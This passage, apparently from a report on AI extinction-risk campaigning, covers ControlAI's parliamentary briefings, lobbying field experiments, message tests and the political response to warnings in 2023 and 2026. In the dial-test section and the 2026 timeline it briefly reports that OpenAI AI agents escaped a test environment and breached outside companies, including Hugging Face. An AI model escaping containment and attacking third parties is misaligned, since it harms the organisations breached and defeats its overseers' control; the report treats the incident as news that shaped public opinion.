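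Orpheus regretted not emphasising loss of control and superintelligence more, and ControlAI's experience suggests that advocates can be blunt about extinction and still get signatures. Orpheus also regretted not bringing a draft bill, which many offices asked to see. ControlAI has since written draft bills. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the superintelligence bill that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says ControlAI has shared another draft with congressional offices in both parties.

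### Field experiments on briefings

Political scientists have tested some of these methods by randomly choosing which legislators or bills an advocate would try to influence. Random choice makes the chosen and unchosen groups similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the advocate's efforts. The experiments in this table all took place in American state legislatures, and none was about AI.

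| Contact | Change in legislators' support |
|---|---|
| Caucus staffer briefs 76 legislators in person on veterans' bills | Cosponsorship rises from 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Staffer repeats the briefings a year later | +4.0 points (standard error 3.1) |
| Outside advocate gives the same briefings that year | −1.2 points (standard error 2.1) |
| Lobbyists email about 200 legislators on education funding, in three experiments | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 points |
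| Lobbyist takes legislators' staff to dinner | +12 points |
| Constituents phone about a bill | 11–12% more likely to support it |
| Constituents email about smoke-free workplaces | +20 points on critical votes |

Zelizer's results are the most encouraging for campaigners. He held the briefings in the first row himself while working for a group of Southern state legislators interested in veterans. Each of the 76 legislators was due to hear about four of 16 bills, picked at random, and Zelizer compared their support for those four with their support for the other 12. The briefings raised cosponsorship (putting one's name to a bill as a supporter) by more than 60%. When one bill turned out to contain a serious drafting error, the legislators briefed on it were less likely to vote for it, which suggests that they listened to the content.

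Every legislator Zelizer approached agreed to a meeting, so his results, unlike ControlAI's figures, can't be skewed by which legislators accept. But Zelizer worked inside the legislature and was explaining bills to help veterans, a cause hardly anyone opposes on principle. The briefings also worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor. If the same is true of AI, ControlAI's meetings may get sympathetic legislators to declare their support without changing sceptics' minds. That would still help a campaign that needs public supporters, but the remaining legislators would be harder to persuade.

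The later experiments are less encouraging for outsiders. In Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer's *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some members of the same Southern legislature in person, while a caucus staffer gave others the same information. The advocate had good relationships there and met nearly everyone assigned to him. Legislators became no more likely to cosponsor the bills, and the margin of error is small enough that an effect as large as Zelizer's original one is unlikely.

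Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust their own institution's staff more than they trust advocates. Their data support this only weakly. The staffer's briefings raised support by an estimated four points, and the gap between the staffer and the advocate was about five points, but either result could easily be due to chance. The conclusion rests largely on the earlier experiment, in which the staffer's effect was clear.

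The three email experiments are less relevant to ControlAI's work. Lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to post a message of support on Twitter, and almost none did, whether or not the lobbyists also sent them a page of facts. ControlAI uses emails mainly to get meetings. All four experiments also took place after the bills had been drafted. Advocates may have more influence earlier, when legislators are still deciding whether a problem deserves a bill, as they were with extinction risk when ControlAI began.

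Informal contact may help. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staff increased public support for a budget item, but only when the lobbyist took them to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol building. García Martínez learned a similar, milder lesson from a colleague, who let an MP queue for coffee even though their short meeting was already running late. The colleague reasoned that a visitor who rushes through the talking points looks like a salesman.

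### Messages from constituents

ControlAI's website helps people write to their representatives about superintelligence. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people have sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. ControlAI has since raised its count to more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. García Martínez says such messages made the problem more salient to MPs and helped the campaign grow.

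There is stronger evidence that constituents can influence legislators than that outside lobbyists can. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole randomly chose which legislators would get phone calls from constituents supporting a bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that getting at least one call made a legislator 11–12% more likely to support the bill, regardless of party or how close the last election had been. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, legislators received emails about smoke-free workplaces. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

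It is doubtful that this carries over to national politics. *Writing Your Representatives*, which recommends such messages as a low-effort way to influence AI policy, acknowledges that the experiments were done in one medium-sized state and one small one, and that members of Congress represent many more people and get more mail. A ban on superintelligence would also meet organised opposition from one of the country's richest industries. Legislators know that a message that takes a minute to send is weak evidence of how a constituent will vote, so a few hundred near-identical emails may count for less than a handful of calls from people who can explain what they want.

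Polls are another way to show legislators what voters think. In an abstract reprinted by Washington Monthly, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson describe surveying 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. But a later field experiment, reported in Kalla's *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), found that most state legislators didn't care to learn what the public thought, and so misjudged it. Legislators who do look at polls will be interested mainly in their own districts, but ControlAI's 79% and 87% are national figures.

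Even if district opinion influences legislators, it may not help campaigners much on extinction, because voters would tell their representative that they are worried about it but care more about prices. Campaigners could focus instead on data centres, which mattered more in the 2026 elections, but ControlAI refuses to support a moratorium on building them because it backs only policies that deal with extinction.

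### Advisers inside government

Zelizer's results suggest that the most persuasive messenger may be someone who already works for the legislature, which is the idea behind placing staff there. A campaigner gets 45 minutes with a legislator, but an adviser is there when a bill needs amending and no outsider is present. British MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Offices with so little help have good reason to welcome someone who understands AI.

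Burnham's account of his own change of mind supports the value of having a knowledgeable person inside government, whoever pays for them. He told MPs that others had to persuade him to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. He said he was now "extremely relieved" to have done so, because the minister, Kanishka Narayan, had greatly improved everyone's understanding within months. However, Burnham was praising his own appointment, and Narayan is an elected politician whom no campaign group placed there.

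In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, funds fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was also a major funder of research on existential risk from AI. Nobody appears to have measured whether offices with such fellows act differently on AI from offices without them. A comparison would be difficult, because the offices that ask for an AI fellow are already interested in AI.

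### Public statements and the people who sign them

Orpheus helped draft the one-sentence 2023 extinction statement but didn't expect much from it, having already seen one open letter fade from attention. Orpheus later thought this work had done over 100 times more good than many other projects. That is only a participant's opinion, but campaigners did use the statement in other efforts to persuade leaders. Orpheus cited it in Washington as soon as it came out, and García Martínez was still handing it to parliamentarians two years later.

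In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement, but this one called for prohibiting what their companies were trying to build.

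Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, signed it. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists a much wider group besides:

- Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser
- Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, conservative commentators
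- evangelical Christian leaders
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and several British and European parliamentarians
- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and the businessman Richard Branson
- Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am

These people's value to the campaign is political, since few of them can add to the evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. A Republican who sees Bannon's name, or a Democrat who sees Rice's, learns that someone on their own side has already taken this position, which makes it less risky for them to take it too. The Independent reports that the organisers included Bannon and Beck to appeal to President Trump's supporters while his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. Miotti similarly cites Bannon, Mullen and Rice as proof of momentum across the political spectrum.

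The signatories were so varied partly because the introduction offered many reasons to sign. It mentioned economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his signature by objecting to AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Russell, who is worried about extinction, wrote that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. A legislator can reasonably conclude that many kinds of people distrust the race to superintelligence, but not that they all fear extinction or would support the same law.

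Some legislators have used the statement to make the case themselves. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, began *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by citing the statement's signatories, then called for an international agreement. Writing an article like this demands more of a politician than signing a statement, because the author has to defend the position in detail.

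Campaigners also choose messengers to suit the argument. ControlAI presents superintelligence as a threat to national security, on which former defence chiefs have authority. When its campaign passed 100 British supporters in December 2025, its leading voices included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Before Sobel introduced his bill, Russell spoke at Westminster to a small audience that included MPs. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report, quotes him warning of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. To reach the wider public, ControlAI has worked on 14 videos with online creators who have over 20 million combined subscribers, though this figure doesn't show how many people watched.

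There seems to be no experiment on whether a general, a pastor or a presenter changes a politician's mind about AI. Zelizer's finding that briefings worked best between like-minded people gives some support to sending an evangelical to persuade an evangelical politician. But this finding comes from comparing bills' sponsors, and everyone in the experiment heard from the same messenger.

### Who pays for the campaigns

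City AM names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as a backer of ControlAI. Tallinn has funded work on existential risk for many years and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. He, Moskovitz and Tuna are among the few technology millionaires and billionaires who have funded much of the advocacy on extinction risk.

In Politico's report, critics of this funding worried that fellows paid by Open Philanthropy would distract Congress from present harms. They also pointed to the foundation's ties to AI companies that might benefit from licensing rules. Opponents of regulation similarly complain that a few rich donors have manufactured a movement the public never asked for.

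The worry about access is reasonable whatever one thinks of the risk. Most citizens can't pay for a policy adviser in a senator's office, and a fellow may shape a bill without voters knowing who paid the fellow's salary. The suspicion that donors want to help AI companies is more plausible for Horizon than for ControlAI, since a ban on superintelligence would presumably hurt Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. Public worry is also hard to call manufactured, because so many Americans were already concerned in early 2023. Donors may, however, have helped turn that worry into organised pressure.

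Campaigners reply that the companies have far more money. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, about 20 for every member of ControlAI's staff.

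## Which messages make people care

Americans find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction, at least when they have to choose between them in a survey. Some campaigners want to reach people through the harms they already worry about, while others think anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should say so. Experiments haven't settled the dispute, because tests of AI warnings have mostly measured opinions within minutes of the message, and none appears to have compared how the two approaches affect officials.

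### The case for naming extinction

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares argues for plain warnings about extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He thinks listeners notice when speakers argue about an issue they privately consider secondary, because the arguments come out slightly wrong. He adds that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

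He also thinks the indirect approach is unnecessary, because some officials are already more worried than the campaigners dare to sound. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, also by Soares, describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

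Soares's other evidence is the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and few of the celebrities who got a cold email answered. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is partly filtered. It shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but it doesn't show how a typical senator or voter would react.

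The dispute over California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from experience which messages work. Soares had advised the drafters of the catastrophic-risk bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped draft it thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had seen the bill as an attempt to burden an ordinary industry, because nobody who feared for everyone's life would ask for annual safety reports. He concedes that he and his friend each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

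### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues think the public has already had a chance to respond to plain warnings. Besides psychological arguments about fear of death and lack of personal experience, they cite Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but even then they were rare, and the British summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Search data is volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, and looking up a news story takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

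They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. A government that wants to protect teenagers from chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could later apply to more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda. They concede that the process could stall at age limits and parental controls, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities.

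Some campaigners already work this way. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for political candidates, recommends talking to voters about five challenges, including job loss and AI's effects on children.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants governments to do. Concern about chatbots harming children could plausibly lead to audits, but not to a ban on superintelligence. The two sides also disagree about how much time is left. An agency set up to inspect chatbots could grow into a serious regulator over 20 years, but probably not over three.

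### Whether starting with a lesser concern is dishonest

Soares's complaint about honesty applies best to a campaigner who doesn't care much about jobs and brings them up to draw people in. A parent who joined a campaign about chatbots could reasonably feel used on learning that its organisers had wanted to halt AI development all along.

But the lesser concerns are real, as Soares himself says of job loss and bioterrorism. Somebody who worries about both unemployment and extinction doesn't lie by mentioning unemployment first, though they are hiding something if they never mention extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tell campaigners to link everyday harms to broader regulation, but they don't say when, or whether, to tell the public that extinction is one of the reasons for it.

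A workable rule from García Martínez, based on ControlAI's briefings, is never to change the message to please one party or avoid upsetting someone. People compare what they were told, and they stop trusting an advocate whose story varies. Campaigners can still choose what to say first.

### Seismic's test of 18 messages

In a study for the Seismic Foundation on 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

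This method, called MaxDiff (short for maximum difference scaling), forces people to choose, like a poll that asks for a single top issue. Suppose ten people see the same four messages, and each picks a best and a worst. The simplest score for a message is its best picks minus its worst picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. The figures in this table are invented.

| Message | Times shown | Best picks | Worst picks | Score |
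|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 10 | 3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Weapons | 10 | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 10 | 1 | 4 | −0.3 |

In the real survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, and the three messages about children scored most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, with existential risk ranked last.

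In the paper's results, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's claim that it did worst in every group is therefore not quite right.

### What last place means

MaxDiff ranks messages only against each other. The scores in the invented example add up to zero because every question produces one best pick and one worst, so some message has to come last even if all four are powerful. Seismic also had no control group, so the test can't show whether any of the 18 messages made people more concerned.

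The test also relied on people to judge what would move them to act, and Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the top result. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about jobs may therefore be compelling without getting people to attend a meeting.

With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health score was low largely because of a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero. Better writing might also have raised the score for extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues varied their tactics, using expert consensus in some messages and storytelling in others, and found that the theme mattered more than the tactic.

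The survey also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026. Fortune (2026) described Coxon's resignation message as the first warning about AI to go truly mainstream, so Americans who took the same test now would find the idea of extinction much more familiar. The ranking may still be the same, since extinction came last among the risks in the ABC poll that October. But that poll asked people how high they thought each risk was, not which message moved them.

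### An evening at Harvard

Plain warnings did better with an audience that had chosen to hear one. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and 89 of the about 180 people who attended completed both surveys.

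The median estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Both figures overstate how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares recorded each answer as the middle of its range. If the middle person in the sample moves up one range, the median jumps by 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The 96% share was up from 93% before Soares spoke, an increase of about two people. The share who strongly agreed changed more clearly, rising from 73% to 85%.

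| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, which fits Soares's view that people take the danger seriously once somebody explains it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, too few to show a trend.

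The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That explains much of why their median was 50% before the talk, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. It also makes the 96% agreement a poor guide to public opinion. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. A random group might have changed its views less because it was less interested, or more because it contained more people new to the subject.

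Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker they liked and could guess what answer he hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have thought harder the second time. Kestin and Soares could have estimated these effects by surveying a similar audience before and after a talk on another topic. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate the talk's effect. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

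A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried seek them out. At Harvard, those who knew more about the subject did not start out with significantly higher estimates of the risk.

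### Real incidents and trusted messengers

A message can also begin with present harms and move on to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested this approach in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. The scripts began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to catastrophic risks and finished with proposals for regulation.

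In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked outsiders, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risk no longer seemed speculative to them.

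Engagious had expected present harms to be enough to prepare people for the idea of catastrophe, but concluded that people also needed a real example. By that account, neither camp's approach would have been enough, whether a blunt statement or a list of everyday harms. But Engagious didn't publish the number of participants, and it made other changes to the script between rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people stupid and acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes, or news in the weeks between rounds, could have contributed to the result.

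In the first round, people also supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. If that is true of voters in general, campaigners for those policies don't need to convince anyone that humanity could die out. They might need to if they want a ban on superintelligence, which wasn't among the six policies.

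### Longer texts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. After reading them, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

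The results on loss of control were inconclusive, even though loss of control is close to what warnings about existential risk are about. There were 97 readers, which may have been too few to detect a small change. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, by contrast, made people think AI was more capable of existential harm.

Hou and colleagues measured the packet's effect by surveying people before and after they read it, but the two surveys asked different questions about testing and loss of control. Some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing may therefore come from the change in questions. The comparison is more reliable for opinions of AI's effect on society, because that question stayed the same.

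The main part of the experiment, with over 700 other people, found that describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference. Campaigners can probably worry less about such wording than about their claims, though Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading.

Books and films are harder to test, because their effects may also depend on reviews, conversations and news coverage. Trippenbach and colleagues credit documentaries such as *An Inconvenient Truth*, about climate change, and *Blackfish*, about captive killer whales, with mobilising the public. There seems to be no comparable experiment on a film about AI, and the Harvard study measured reactions to a talk, not to reading the book.

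### From opinion to action

The messages that change people's minds may not be the ones that get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults. Most talked for a few minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition. A control group talked with one about a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

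The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions that most improved people's opinion of the petition did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

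Hackenburg and colleagues' failure to find a link between opinion and action is less certain than the effect on signatures, because they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. With so few, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Seismic's ranking as a guide to what people will do.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already supported it. Some of the people that campaigners on extinction want to reach have never taken the risk seriously and need a reason to. Many others already tell pollsters that extinction is likely but rank AI low among issues, and a specific request might do more to get them to act than another argument.

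None of the petitions was about extinction from AI. The closest was from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and called for action to stop nuclear war. The effect on signing was fairly consistent across the petitions, so the prospect of mass death doesn't necessarily stop people from acting, at least when acting takes a minute and they are being paid to take part in a study. Most people have also known about the danger of nuclear war all their lives.

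None of these tests followed people for weeks or months to see whether they returned to their earlier views. That matters especially for a cause that depends on voters remembering it on election day and legislators working on it for years.

### Whether the same messages work on officials

Nobody knows whether a message that works on the public also works on officials. In the closest experiment, Schiff and Schiff emailed American state legislators, though apparently none of the messages was about extinction. Regardless of party, legislators engaged as much with messages about AI's social and ethical effects as with messages about economics and competition between countries.

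The British briefings show that a message about extinction can persuade parliamentarians to sign a statement, but ControlAI never tried a different message on a similar group. Talking about children might have won more signatures, though for a weaker statement.

Officials and the public may respond to different messages. In Seismic's test, messages about jobs and children did better when they described the risk than when they appealed to consensus. With parliamentarians, García Martínez relies on the consensus shown by the signatories of the 2023 statement. Warnings from company heads failed with American conservatives in the focus groups, whereas García Martínez noticed little difference between British parties. It mattered more whether a parliamentarian had, for example, trained in computer science or had a child working in technology.

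A politician who signs a statement also has to explain why to constituents and colleagues, unlike a voter who finds a message moving in a survey. García Martínez therefore tries to give politicians arguments they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built".

Schiff and Schiff's method could answer the question fairly cheaply. A campaign could split a legislature at random, invite one half to a briefing on extinction and the other half to one on children and jobs, then count how many in each half attend, how many speak about AI in debates and how many sponsor a bill.

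## Whether leaders' attention turns into policy

Politicians have paid serious attention to extinction risk twice, in 2023 and in autumn 2026. Both times, leaders made speeches and proposals within weeks, but few of the proposals became binding. By 4 December 2026, nearly three months after the latest warnings, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI. The White House's main response was an agreement that companies could break without penalty.

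### Four stages from attention to law

Leaders' attention has to pass through four stages to become policy. First, leaders hear the argument for the risk and think it might matter. Second, they say so in public. Third, they propose a specific measure, such as a bill or a draft order. Fourth, a government makes the measure binding through a law, a regulation or an executive order.

Each stage is usually harder for a politician than the one before. Noticing the issue takes an hour and happens in private. A speech may annoy some donors, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. Proposing a policy means specifying who would have to change their behaviour, which creates opponents, and enacting it means defeating or appeasing them.

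Leaders don't always go through the stages in order. A few legislators can write a bill before most of their colleagues have heard of the problem, and a new president can cancel a predecessor's order. Voluntary agreements fall between proposing and enacting, because they are written and signed but nobody can enforce them.

### The first episode, 2023

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to the European Parliament. On 1 and 2 November the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to cooperate and meet again, but did not agree on any rules. Britain and the United States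 each set up an AI safety institute to test new models.

In Washington, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI that autumn. At the first, he asked guests including Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. A later forum was partly about doomsday scenarios. In 2024 the senators who ran the forums published a report that left it to the Senate's committees to write any rules. The report recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and on safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Two years later John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, admitted to "a perception that we haven't done anything".

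Some measures became binding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, placed special duties on the makers of models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 could not have prompted it, though they could have influenced its contents.

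### How attention was lost

In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who signed the extinction statement, said that even he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI, and called for regulation. By spring 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and doubted that Congress needed to crack down. He told Politico that being scared was not enough to justify legislation, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. His co-chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" and said that scepticism about them seemed to be spreading.

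Politico's article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* attributed this change to a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. The lobbyists argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would help China. Obernolte made his remarks after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

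The order of events fits Politico's explanation, but it also fits others. Any cautious legislator might ask for a specific harm, as Lieu did, when a danger had not yet produced an incident. Public concern about extinction also fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, so legislators' interest may have declined with it. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, may never have been very worried.

Both men later sponsored bills on advanced AI, although the industry had far more lobbyists by then. Obernolte may have changed his mind less than this suggests. In 2024 he rejected the idea of licensing AI itself. The FRONTIER Act, which he wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead license the organisations that audit AI companies. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would also replace the laws on advanced models in California, New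 York and Illinois with federal rules. Many AI companies want a single national standard.

The retreat became official policy in 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. The US AI Safety Institute has since changed its name twice, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

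Republicans in Congress also tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, first for ten years and then for five. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1 in July 2025. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight* that many opponents were worried about child safety and copyright. The vote also left states free to regulate catastrophic risk, which California did that September.

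### The warnings of autumn 2026

Some leaders had started paying attention again before the summer of 2026. At a House roundtable in April, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office. The same month, Anthropic briefed senior officials about its newest model. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the briefing added to anxiety inside the administration, which drafted an order for voluntary reviews of new models and then postponed it. Trump signed such an order in June.

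The main events that followed were these:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, during a test.
- **Later that summer:** More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. It deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
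- **The following days:** Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.
- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed within hours.

Amodei also promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising anything similar. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Four subscribers to AI services sued, arguing that companies break competition law when they agree to slow down. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows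 a weakness of voluntary restraint, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals but may be sued if it coordinates with them.

### What Congress proposed

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's resignation, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a select committee, and Ro Khanna of California wanted a new federal agency. But one senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

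Bernie Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) points out that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. Company heads had been the most prominent guests at Schumer's first forum in 2023.

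The table lists the main federal proposals on catastrophic risk, based on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and later news reports.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require outside audits and let the commerce secretary halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced 23 July; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
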